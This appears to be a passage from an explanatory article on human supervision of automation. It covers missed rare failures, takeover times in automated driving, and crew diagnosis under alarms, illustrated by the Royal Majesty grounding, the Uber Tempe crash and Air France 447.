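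Some of the misses could be hasty key presses. When researchers let people correct their last answer, the effect disappeared with one set of laboratory displays but persisted with realistic X-ray images of luggage, so haste doesn't explain all of the misses.

People seem to miss extremely rare targets even more often. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a mobile game in which players screen luggage. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Rarity may not account for the whole gap, because players also had less chance to learn what the rarest items looked like, and some of those items may have been harder to recognise. Supervisors of automated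 systems share the first problem, because they have had no practice in recognising a failure they have never seen.

When targets are rare, people can miss a larger share of them but fewer in total. In 1,000 of Wolfe and colleagues' displays, people would miss about 35 of 500 tools (7%) when tools were common, but only about 3 of 10 (30%) when they were rare.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

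The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with more than 1,500 people on board. Within an hour, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating position from the ship's heading and speed without allowing for wind or current. It signalled the change with a beep lasting about a second and small letters on its display. The autopilot kept steering by these estimates for about 34 hours, until the ship ran aground, without injuries, near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where the officers believed it was.

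The officers had far more time than any participant in these experiments. The ship drifted off course at an average of half a mile an hour, and for most of the voyage someone could have corrected the error with a small change of heading, but nobody noticed it.

The officers did plot the ship's position every hour, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the grounding (1997). But they took the positions from the same GPS receiver that was feeding the autopilot, so their plots agreed with the autopilot however far the ship had drifted. The autopilot also compared the GPS position with a dead-reckoning estimate, but once the receiver was using dead reckoning too, the two agreed and no alarm sounded. A separate Loran-C receiver, which used land-based radio signals, could have exposed the error, but the officers treated it as a backup in case the GPS failed and did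 not compare its positions with the GPS positions.

The officers continued to believe that the ship was on course despite later clues that it was not. The chief officer saw a radar echo about where he expected a buoy and took it for that buoy, but it came from a different one that marked a wreck. The second officer could not find the next buoy but told the captain that he had seen it. Lookouts reported lights and, shortly before the grounding, discoloured water ahead.

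The Safety Board attributed the accident partly to the watch officers' overreliance on automation and to the second officer's failure to act on the clues. It also blamed the cruise line's training and the design of the bridge equipment. The 1993 experiment explains only part of this. Its participants missed readings they could have understood at a glance, whereas the ship's officers looked repeatedly at a position that seemed normal. Seeing the small letters would not have helped an officer who didn't know what they meant.

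### When better automation leaves more failures uncorrected

If more reliable automation gets less careful supervision, an improvement to the automation can make the whole system worse. The calculation is simple:

undetected failures = failures of the automation × share the supervisor misses.

Suppose a machine fails 1,000 times a year and its supervisor detects 82% of the failures. The supervisor misses 18%, or 180 failures. Now suppose a better machine lulls the supervisor into detecting only 33%, and so missing 67%. The number of undetected failures stays the same if

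new failure rate ÷ old failure rate = 0.18 ÷ 0.67 = 0.27.

The new machine must therefore fail less than about 27% as often as the old one, or fewer than about 269 times a year, to make the whole system safer. If it failed half as often as the old one, undetected failures would rise from 180 to 335 a year.

The 1993 figures allow such a comparison within one experiment. The table is based on the assumption that people detected 33% of failures at either reliability setting when the automation's reliability was constant, and 82% throughout when it varied.

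| Automation | Malfunctions it misses, per 1,000 | Malfunctions that the person also misses |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, better setting | 125 | 84 |
| Constant, worse setting | 438 | 293 |
| Switching between the two | 281 | 51 |

On these assumptions, the switching automation missed more than twice as many malfunctions as the constant automation at its better setting, but people caught enough of them that fewer went uncorrected overall. Even so, few people would deliberately make an aircraft system worse to keep its crew alert. The switching automation also left people with more malfunctions to correct, which would have taken time from their other tasks.

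The harm from inattention is limited here because even a supervisor who noticed nothing would miss only as many failures as the machine had. So a new machine that fails less than 18% as often as the old one must leave fewer failures undetected, however badly people supervise it. A small improvement in reliability could leave more failures undetected, but a hundredfold improvement is almost certainly worth having.

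Even when a machine is highly reliable, engineers can underestimate its risk if they count on a supervisor to catch its failures. If their safety assessment is based on supervisors detecting 82% of failures, but supervisors actually detect 33%, nearly four times as many failures will go undetected as the engineers expected. The machine may be safer than its predecessor and still not meet the safety standard that justified its use.

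In the experiment by Skitka and colleagues, students without an aid missed 3% of events, while students with one missed 41% of the events it failed to mention. If students responded to every event the aid did mention, it would reduce total misses as long as it overlooked fewer than about 7% of events (0.03 ÷ 0.41). This calculation leaves out commission errors, so an aid that also gives bad advice would have to overlook fewer events than that to be worth having.

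### Does "complacency" explain anything?

Dekker and Hollnagel argued in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004) that the term "complacency" labels behavior without explaining it. In their view, human factors research often replaces one broad term with another, such as overconfidence or contentment, without breaking either down into measurable mental processes. The reasoning can also be circular, which makes it impossible to disprove. An investigator decides that a crew was complacent because it missed something, then gives complacency as the reason the crew missed it.

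Accident classifications give some support to this criticism. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article by an aviation consultancy, reports that British rail investigators found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of track-worker accidents and incidents back to 2005, more than any other factor. A factor that common may be real, but it gives an employer little idea of what to change. The same article describes a 2012 proposal by Innes-Jones to ask instead whether people recognised a risk and how much risk they were willing to accept. Those questions are more precise, but they work better for a track worker who can see that trains are running than for a ship's officer who doesn't know that the GPS has failed.

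Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" because it encourages managers to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address all the mechanisms that can lead people to miss things when an alerting system stays silent. On the Royal Majesty, for example, a louder and longer alarm might have helped more than telling the crew to trust automation less. Lützhöft and Dekker also examined the ship's grounding, in *On Your Watch* (2002), and emphasised how badly the automation worked with the crew.

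Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that missing a signal does not prove complacency, because even a perfect monitor would miss some. A person with several tasks has to divide their time among them, so they are complacent only if they check the automation less often than the best possible division of their time would require. In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, they add that so-called complacency may instead be "the fault of poor systems design".

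A simple model shows how different this standard is from counting misses. Suppose each check costs k minutes of other work, failures come at random at a rate of λ per minute, and each minute that a failure goes unnoticed costs c minutes of work. If the supervisor checks every T minutes, a failure lasts T/2 minutes on average before the next check. Then

cost per minute = k/T + λcT/2,

which is lowest when

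T = √(2k/λc).

In an invented example, a check takes 0.1 minutes, each minute of delay in noticing a failure wastes 20 minutes, and the machine fails once every 100 minutes. The best interval between checks is 1 minute. If the machine becomes a hundred times more reliable, the best interval is 10 minutes, and the average delay in noticing a failure rises from 30 seconds to 5 minutes. If, unknown to the supervisor, every failure becomes irreversible after two minutes, a supervisor who follows the model's best intervals will catch every failure of the old machine in time but only a fifth of the new machine's.

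A supervisor who knew about the two-minute limit should behave differently. If all that matters is catching each failure within two minutes, checking every two minutes catches them all. Checking every four minutes halves both the effort and the number caught, so if checking is worthwhile at all, it is worth doing every two minutes. Greater reliability does not justify longer gaps between checks unless failures are so rare that checking is not worthwhile.

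*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* also concluded, for a flight simulation with several tasks, that the best way to divide attention was the same whatever the automation's reliability. The paper applied its model to data from an earlier experiment and found that people using constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, as the complacency account predicts. But they became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reliable automation had gradually made them complacent. The result depends on the penalties the model assigns to looking and to missing a failure. Even so, it makes poor detection weak evidence of complacency unless someone has also worked out how often the person should have looked.

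Defenders of the concept of complacency have two good answers. First, Parasuraman and colleagues tested it in an experiment rather than inferring it from an accident. They set the workload and the pattern of reliability in advance and found that both affected detection, a claim that others can test whether or not they call the effect complacency. Second, researchers can measure checking directly. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) gave participants an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated spacecraft life-support system, and recorded how many of the readings needed to verify each diagnosis the participants looked at. This gives a standard for sufficient checking that does not depend on whether anyone missed a failure, although it does not settle whether full verification was the best use of participants' time.

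The experiments therefore support using "complacency" as the name for a repeatable effect, but they do not justify using it to explain a particular accident. An investigator would need to establish what the crew should have checked, how often, and whether the check could have revealed the fault. The Royal Majesty's officers, for example, would not have discovered the fault even by reading the GPS every minute.

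## Taking back control from automation at short notice

The Royal Majesty's officers had 34 hours to discover that their ship was off course. A driver or pilot supervising automation may have only a few seconds to take over a task that the machine has been doing. This is difficult because people who watch a task instead of performing it lose track of the situation and, over the years, lose skill. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

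In 1995, Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task and an expert system (a program that worked out the decisions for them), then made the system fail. As Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019) recount in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, people responded more slowly just after the failure than when they worked by hand. The delay was smaller if the expert system had been doing only part of the job. Slow decisions also went with a poor grasp of the situation, which Endsley and Kiris attributed to people receiving information passively instead of working through it.

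A driver who watches one thing continuously can react in about a second, according to *Behavioural impacts of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Brookhuis, de Waard and Janssen, 2001). A driver who has been dividing attention between several things must also catch up with the situation and diagnose the failure, which can take many seconds.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. Automation can gather information, interpret it, choose an action or carry the action out. In a hospital, for example, a machine might flag abnormal symptoms, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or run the infusion pump. The researchers counted automation as greater if it covered later stages or did more of the work within a stage.

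The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and calculated how that ranking correlated with performance, on a scale from −1 to +1. More automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked (+0.51, from 16 studies) and with worse performance when people had to resume the task after it failed (−0.34, from nine studies). The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

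Only five of the nine studies found that more automation made recovery worse. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), one of the studies in the meta-analysis, found that more automation went with better awareness of the situation and a higher workload, both the reverse of the general trend. The ranking method treats every statistically significant difference alike, whatever its size, so a designer can use the correlations to judge how consistent the effect is but not how many seconds an operator will lose.

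Onnasch and colleagues thought the harm was greatest when automation went beyond interpreting information and began to choose actions. In the six studies that crossed this boundary, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. But judging by the results they list for each study, only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and both were by members of the same team. Two studies are weak evidence for a design rule, although the idea is plausible because choosing an action forces a person to think about the situation.

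Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, so Jamieson and Skraaning tested the effect with professional operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). The crews ran test procedures on a computerised system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of automation. Greater automation did not significantly harm the crews' handling of failures, and it improved their situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

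Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Their most important objection is that the automation never failed. A plant valve did not close, but the procedure system was still working and may well have helped the crew respond. They also point out that the study did not measure routine performance and had only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to detect a difference. It measured situation awareness by asking operators which plant readings mattered, but not what those readings were. The operators' ratings of their own experience of being out of the loop also fitted the lumberjack model.

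In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions. They had argued earlier that complex systems are fundamentally different from simple ones, so results from simple tasks cannot predict how people will perform in a control room. Wickens and colleagues concede that few studies have used real operators in realistic settings. But their objection about the valve seems right. The nuclear study did not test what happens when the automation itself breaks down, so the question remains open for expert operators.

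### When the car asks the driver to take over

Researchers have measured takeovers far more often in driving than in control rooms. The standards body SAE International sorts driving automation into numbered levels. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and step in when necessary. At Level 3, the driver may do something else until the car issues a takeover request. A Level 3 driver therefore usually gets a warning, while a Level 2 driver may have to notice a failure that the car has not detected.

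Takeover time is the time from the request to take control, or from the event that calls for a response, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

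At 120 km/h, a car covers 33.3 metres every second.

| Situation | Time | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Average for braking at a conspicuous red stop sign | 0.87 s | 29 m |
| Average across all the studies | 2.72 s | 91 m |
| Average after a request with a 60-second countdown | 19.8 s | 660 m |

The distances in the table end where the driver first responds. If the driver then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, the car needs another 79 metres to stop. A driver with the average takeover time would need about 170 metres altogether.

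The drivers who averaged 19.8 seconds may have been able to respond sooner, since people tend to take longer when they have more time. In experiments that compared short and long time budgets, drivers with the long budget took an average of 1.35 seconds more. Some of them probably used the extra time well, by checking their mirrors or adjusting their seat. A short takeover time can even be a bad sign, because some studies found that drivers under pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

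Other differences in takeover time are harder to explain as choice. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds on average, in which a car at 120 km/h travels 44 metres. A visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds. Drivers were a second faster at their second takeover than at their first. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, so many of the published averages come partly from drivers who had just practised, while a driver on a real motorway may not have taken over for months.

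The average also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take to respond, and they are the most likely to crash. The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds that Zhang and colleagues report measures how much the averages varied between experimental conditions, not how much individual drivers varied. They did find that drivers varied more in conditions where the average was longer. Suppose that individual takeover times average 2.72 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.3 seconds (an invented figure) and follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses. Then one driver in 20 would take longer than 5.2 seconds and one in 100 longer than 7 seconds, by which time the car would have travelled 235 metres.

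Earlier reviews disagreed somewhat about how much warning is enough. One called anything under 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, while another suggested that 10 seconds was adequate. Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend a safe figure, because accidents may come from rare extremes, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and averages reveal little about those cases. Only five of the studies used a real car. Nearly all the data comes from simulators, where drivers may feel less urgency because nobody can get hurt.

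### When the driver has to notice

In the same meta-analysis, drivers took over an average of only 0.58 seconds sooner with a takeover request than without one. That average may understate how much a request helps, because researchers can calculate a takeover time only for drivers who take over. If 10 of 20 drivers respond after 2.5 seconds and the other 10 never respond, the average takeover time is still 2.5 seconds.

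In a 1999 experiment by de Waard and colleagues, twenty people drove a simulated car on an automated highway, sometimes in a line of cars only a quarter of a second apart. In an emergency, the automation malfunctioned and drivers had to take over speed control to avoid coming within 10 centimetres of another vehicle, but only half of them did.

With 20 people, the true proportion could be anywhere from about a quarter to three-quarters. The setting may also have made the failure hard to recognise, because drivers had grown used to following a quarter of a second behind the car ahead. At 100 km/h that is seven metres, a distance that would normally alarm them. De Waard and colleagues concluded that failures should be conspicuous and that drivers who may have to take over should not have a passive role. Strand and colleagues later found that more drivers failed to respond at all when the car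 handled the steering as well as the speed.

Hazards become harder to notice the longer a driver supervises an automated car. In a 2018 experiment by Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, people watched for hazards for 40 minutes while a simulated car drove itself. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and took longer to respond to those they did detect. They also found the task demanding and stressful. Similarly, in another simulator study, described by Cabrall and colleagues, people found supervising Level 2 automation more exhausting than either driving themselves or using Level 3.

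Greenlee's drivers were told to look for hazards and had nothing else to do, whereas drivers on real roads can be distracted by their phones. Banks and colleagues filmed people using Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, on public roads and saw signs of complacency and excessive trust. They suggested that a person should either drive or have no responsibility for driving. However, the evidence on how far drivers disengage is mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies found drivers looking away from the road much more often when the automation was on, and that results on mental workload also conflict.

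Manufacturers use warnings to keep drivers attentive, but some have been slow. In Teslas from about 2017, a driver whose hands seemed to be off the wheel first got a message on the dashboard. The first beep came about 15 seconds later, and in that time a car at 120 km/h would travel half a kilometre. The warnings were also triggered by the driver's hands, not the road ahead, so they could not alert the driver to an obstacle the automation had missed.

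### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph (71 km/h), and its only occupant was an operator whose job was to watch the road and intervene if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data.

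| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 s | The lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects her, and the software classifies her as an unknown object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 s | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 s | The software classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round her |
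| 1.2 s | The software recognises a bicycle in the car's path and an imminent collision, but holds back its response for one second |
| 0.2 s | An alert sounds and the car begins to slow down |
| 0.02 s | The operator takes hold of the steering wheel |
| 0.7 s after | The operator brakes |

The operator had been looking down at a phone streaming a television programme and looked up about a second before the impact. The alert came only 0.2 seconds beforehand, too late to be of use. The fastest average takeover time in any of the conditions that Zhang and colleagues collected was 0.69 seconds. Without the deliberate delay, the alert would have come 1.2 seconds before the impact, which would probably still have been too late.

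An alert at the first radar detection could have given the operator enough time to stop. If the operator had begun to brake 2.7 seconds later, 2.9 seconds would have remained before impact, or about 57 metres at the car's speed. Hard braking from that speed takes about 28 metres. But at the first detection the software had not identified a hazard. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings, and every time it reclassified Herzberg it discarded the record of her earlier movement, which it needed to predict her path. Sounding an alert for every unidentified object would have produced a great many false alarms.

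The one-second delay was also meant to reduce false alarms, in which the car would brake hard for things that were not there. Uber relied on the operator to act during the delay. It had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. The design therefore depended on a person noticing the hazard without help, on a quiet road, after many uneventful trips. Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier.

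The Safety Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and said the contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

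### Who answers for a supervised car

Crashes involving privately owned cars raise the same issue. In April 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration closed a long investigation of Tesla's Autopilot. In 211 of the 467 crashes it classified, the front of the car hit another vehicle or an obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The agency judged Tesla's system for keeping drivers engaged too weak for what Autopilot allowed them to do. These crashes show how supervision fails, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate because nobody counted the times a driver stepped in and avoided a crash.

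In October 2025 the regulator opened an investigation into Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), after reports that cars had run red lights and entered the wrong lane. Among other things, it set out to examine whether drivers had any warning or enough time to respond. This is a different failure from the one in the 211 crashes. A driver who is watching the road may see the red light and reasonably expect the car to stop, and by the time it is clear the car won't, little of the time budget is left.

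In 2019 a driver using Autopilot dropped his phone and was reaching for it when his Tesla went through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. He had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and he admitted that he was at fault. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami nevertheless held Tesla 33% responsible and awarded about $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The jury did not accept that telling the driver to pay attention relieved Tesla of all responsibility, though a verdict on one crash is not evidence about drivers in general.

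### What pilots forget

A distracted driver still knows how to drive, but Bainbridge's warning about fading skill applies to pilots who have spent years supervising an autopilot. In a 1991 survey cited by Brookhuis and colleagues, pilots said that automation reduced their workload but harmed their flying skills, and that it was important to fly part of every trip by hand.

In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varying the amount of automation in routine and unusual situations. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had much more trouble with the thinking that goes with manual flight, and often struggled to keep track of the aircraft's position without a map display, decide on the next navigation step, and recognise that an instrument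 had failed.

Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep these cognitive skills if they follow what the automation is doing and lose them if their minds wander. But they tested each pilot only once, so they could not show how good the pilots had been before. Some may never have been very good at navigating without a map.

Hand-flying skill may be less durable than this result suggests. In a larger simulator study published in 2016, Haslbeck and Hoermann asked 126 airline pilots to fly an approach by hand, without the usual guidance. Pilots with less recent practice, particularly those on long-haul fleets, who make few landings, flew less precisely. Both results can be true if a pilot who is out of practice flies less accurately but still well enough to land. Regular hand-flying would address that loss of precision, but doing it in good conditions with every instrument working gives a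 pilot no practice in recognising when one is wrong.

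## Diagnosing a failure under time pressure and many alarms

A pilot who notices a problem still has to diagnose it, and the same sign can suggest opposite remedies. An airliner that starts to shake at high altitude may be flying too slowly, in which case the pilot should lower the nose, but a pilot who believes it is flying too fast will want to raise it. Noticing the shaking a few seconds earlier does not help the pilot decide which to do.

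### From a shock to an explanation

Startle and surprise can both get in the way of a diagnosis. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026) describes startle as a response to something abrupt, intense and apparently threatening. People first blink, hunch their shoulders and bend their arms by reflex, typically within a tenth of a second. If the threat persists, a longer stress response follows, and their heartbeat and breathing speed up. Surprise is a response to an event that does not match what the person expected and that they cannot immediately explain.

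Startle and surprise can each occur without the other. In an example from Inside Science, lightning or turbulence in a storm may startle a pilot who knew it was likely. An autopilot that suddenly switches itself off can cause both reactions. Surprise seems to be a much more common problem than startle. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* cites an analysis of a US aviation safety database that found 902 reports of surprise and 134 of startle between 1994 and 2013. Those reports are voluntary, so the counts don't measure how often either reaction happens or does harm.

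In a model developed by Annemarie Landman and her colleagues in the Netherlands, people interpret events through a "frame", a familiar pattern they use to understand what is going on and what to expect. A surprised pilot has to find a frame that fits the new evidence, which takes deliberate thought, and stress disrupts that thinking. Attention may also narrow. According to *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise*, pilots can concentrate on confirming the wrong frame instead of looking for other information, and conflicting or ambiguous signs make the right one harder to find.

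A practised response avoids much of the work of diagnosis, but a crew that knows the right drill may never begin it if they don't recognise the situation it belongs to. The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, distinguishes three kinds of response in its 2012 report on Air France flight 447. An automatic response depends on recognising a very specific sign. Following a rule or checklist requires the pilot to identify the problem correctly first. A pilot can also work out a response to a new problem from general knowledge, but this is slow and takes a lot of mental effort.

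### Familiar emergencies in an unfamiliar form

Casner, Geven and Williams tested whether pilots could recognise emergencies they had practised many times (*The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, 2013, described in the 2015 news release *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?*). In a simulator, they gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies from routine training: a stall, an engine failure on take-off and a sudden change of wind near the ground. Each pilot faced the emergencies both in the usual training form and in a less predictable one.

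When the emergencies came in their usual form, the pilots responded appropriately and much alike. When the same emergencies came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly between pilots. Casner and colleagues suggested that predictable training gives pilots plenty of practice in carrying out a response but little in recognising when to use it. A study of 18 pilots is too small to estimate reliably how often airline crews would fail, but the comparison is strong because the same pilots had just shown that they knew what to do.

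Landman's team, from Delft University of Technology and the research organisation TNO, has tried to improve recognition through more varied training, as it describes in the air traffic safety magazine HindSight (2022). In one simulator experiment, one group of pilots practised with predictable scenarios and another with unpredictable, varied ones. The second group coped better with a later failure that neither group expected. The groups did not differ significantly on separate control tests, so the second group's better performance does not seem to be simply because it had better pilots. The result shows a benefit soon after training, but airline pilots may go years before they face a serious failure.

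Chen and colleagues measured how much startle and surprise slow people's thinking during a failure. Twenty-six professional pilots each flew a simulated light twin-engined aircraft through eight scenarios, including an engine failure, a lightning strike, a blank flight display, a false stall alarm and two uneventful flights. While flying, they heard a number every 2.5 seconds and had to click once if it was odd and twice if it was even. They had done the same task on the runway for comparison. After each flight, they rated their startle and surprise from 1 to 5.

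Pilots took 49 milliseconds longer to answer for each extra point on the startle scale, after allowing for differences between pilots and scenarios. Surprise had no significant effect of its own. The gap between the lowest and highest startle ratings therefore corresponds to a delay of about 0.2 seconds, which would rarely decide the outcome of an emergency.

The differences between the scenarios were larger.

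| Scenario | Average startle rating | Average surprise rating | Extra time to answer, compared with the runway | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal take-off | 1.17 | 1.91 | 0.13 s | −2 points |
| Lightning strike | 3.28 | 3.44 | 0.12 s | −5 points |
| Blank flight display | 2.07 | 3.94 | 0.17 s | −2 points |
| False stall alarm | 2.85 | 4.32 | 0.29 s | −10 points |
| Engine failure | 2.76 | 4.01 | 0.46 s | −30 points |

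The lightning startled pilots most but slowed them no more than an ordinary take-off did. The engine failure, which they had to counteract by hand, slowed them far more, and the delay lasted for all 28 seconds measured. The false stall alarm also had a lasting effect although it required no action, possibly because it kept sounding. So controlling the aircraft and hearing a persistent alarm seem to have interfered with thinking more than being startled did.

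The experiment does not settle how surprise affects diagnosis, because pilots could deal with most of these events without finding the cause. Chen and colleagues suggest that the events were too simple to require much rethinking. They had also told the pilots to put flying first, so pilots who were slow to answer about an unusual number may partly have been right to wait. More experienced pilots lost less time, but they were also older, and the study could not separate the effects of age and experience.

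### One broken sensor, many alarms

In a modern aircraft, a single failure can look like several. Many systems read the same sensors, and each may raise its own alert when the readings stop making sense. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the 737 MAX, describes how one faulty reading of the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, set off several alerts at once. The alerts indicate the consequences of the failure, and the crew has to work back from them to the cause.

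Several alarms at once ought to suggest a shared cause. In a made-up example, three systems each fail on one flight in 10,000. If the failures are independent, all three will happen on the same flight once in a trillion flights. If all three systems depend on one sensor that fails on one flight in 100,000, a sensor failure is ten million times more likely than three independent failures. But pilots can reason this way only if they know which systems share the sensor and have time to think.

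Checklists can hinder diagnosis. They are generally written for one symptom or fault in an aircraft that otherwise mostly works, so a crew with five alerts may have five plausible checklists and no instruction on which to do first. Trying them in turn also uses up the available time. If reading and understanding each message took six seconds, seven messages would take 42 seconds, before the crew had corrected anything.

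Alarms also compete with one another for attention. *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (2005), a NASA report by Burian, Barshi and Dismukes that the NTSB draws on, found that emergencies raise pilots' workload and that competing alerts can exceed what people can process. Pilots' attention may then narrow, so they respond late or deal with the wrong problem first. Making an alarm louder may not help, because people under a heavy workload can fail to register a sound. The BEA cites research in which people favoured what they saw over what they heard when the two conflicted, which is a particular danger in a cockpit full of displays.

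### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. At about 35,000 feet, ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air to determine the aircraft's speed. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilot flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled: its wings met the air at too steep an angle to support it. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

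The table follows the BEA's reconstruction. ECAM is the Airbus display that lists failures and the actions to take.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What the crew saw or heard | What they could infer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The autopilot alarm sounds, and the automatic thrust control then switches off | They had to fly by hand, but the alarm gave no reason |
| 3 s | ECAM shows a maximum speed but no minimum speed | Flying too fast might be the main danger |
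| 5 to 8 s | The stall warning sounds twice, for less than a second each time | The aircraft was close to a stall, or the warning was false |
| 11 s | The second pilot says that they have "lost the speeds" | The speed readings were unreliable, which was the right place to start |
| 13 to 20 s | The second pilot reads out ECAM messages about the thrust control and "alternate law" | The aircraft had lost its automatic protection against stalling, if they remembered what "alternate law" meant |
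| 31 s | The left speed display becomes correct again | The aircraft had slowed by about 50 knots, if they could trust the display |
| 46 s | The stall warning begins to sound continuously, and the aircraft soon starts to shake | They were stalling, unless the warning was false and the shaking came from excessive speed |
| About 97 s | The captain returns and the stall warning stops | The stall seemed to be over, although it had become much worse |

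The pilots noticed trouble at once and identified the loss of airspeed readings within about eleven seconds. Airbus's procedure for this was to set a known nose angle and engine power and ignore the speed displays. Neither pilot called for it. According to the BEA, the cockpit messages did not help them connect the lost readings with the procedure.

The aircraft's flight control computers had a check designed to detect the blockage of several probes, and it worked. But the crew received messages only about the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change to alternate law, and none saying that the computers had rejected the speed readings. The ECAM display could also show only seven lines of messages at a time, and because it ranked them by priority, new messages quickly replaced old ones. The second pilot read them out haltingly when he could have been watching the climb.

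Another alert, which signals that the aircraft has left its selected altitude, also sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. The crew could have silenced it with a button, but the button was not lit. They had heard an alarm for most of the emergency by the time the stall warning returned, and the BEA could not rule out that they never identified it.

### A stall that looked like something else

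Some of the other information was misleading. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that shows the pilot where to point the nose, vanished and reappeared several times. Just before the continuous stall warning, it reappeared, indicating a gentle climb. The pilot flying may have followed it, since he could have taken the bars' return to mean they were working again. The BEA also thought he might have believed the aircraft was going too fast. His theoretical training had linked shaking with both a stall and excessive speed, although on the A330 it occurs only as the aircraft approaches a stall.

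Later the stall warning became misleading. The system rejected angle-of-attack readings whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, which stopped the warning. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by pulling the nose up, which silenced it. Air France defended its crew partly by saying that the stall alarm had malfunctioned, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Human, technical errors caused Rio-Paris crash*. The alarm worked as designed, but its designers had not meant it to be used at such low speeds.

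All three pilots had practised flying without reliable airspeed, the two co-pilots within the previous six months. In that exercise the failure came shortly after take-off, with the automatic protections still on and no alarms, but over the Atlantic it came in cruise, with the protections gone and many alarms sounding. Casner and colleagues created the same difficulty in their simulator.

The messages are only part of the explanation. The BEA found the pilot's first sharp pull on the controls fairly easy to understand as a startled reaction, but it had only possible explanations for why he kept the nose up. The blocked probes made the left speed display wrong for 29 seconds and the right one for 61 seconds at most, so for over three minutes the crew's main problem was the stall.

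In its wider conclusion about relying on crews as a safeguard, the BEA noted that the aircraft's safety case assumed pilots would first steady the plane and then diagnose the failure. On this flight, each task made the other harder, and the crew managed neither.

### Why other crews came through

The BEA compared reports from 17 other events in which crews lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and survived. These crews also found the situation hard to analyse and rarely called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. Some struggled to choose a procedure because there were so many warnings. Many thought the stall warning did not match what the aircraft was doing. The head of the BEA, Jean-Paul Troadec, said the accident could no doubt have happened to other crews, Hürriyet Daily News reported.

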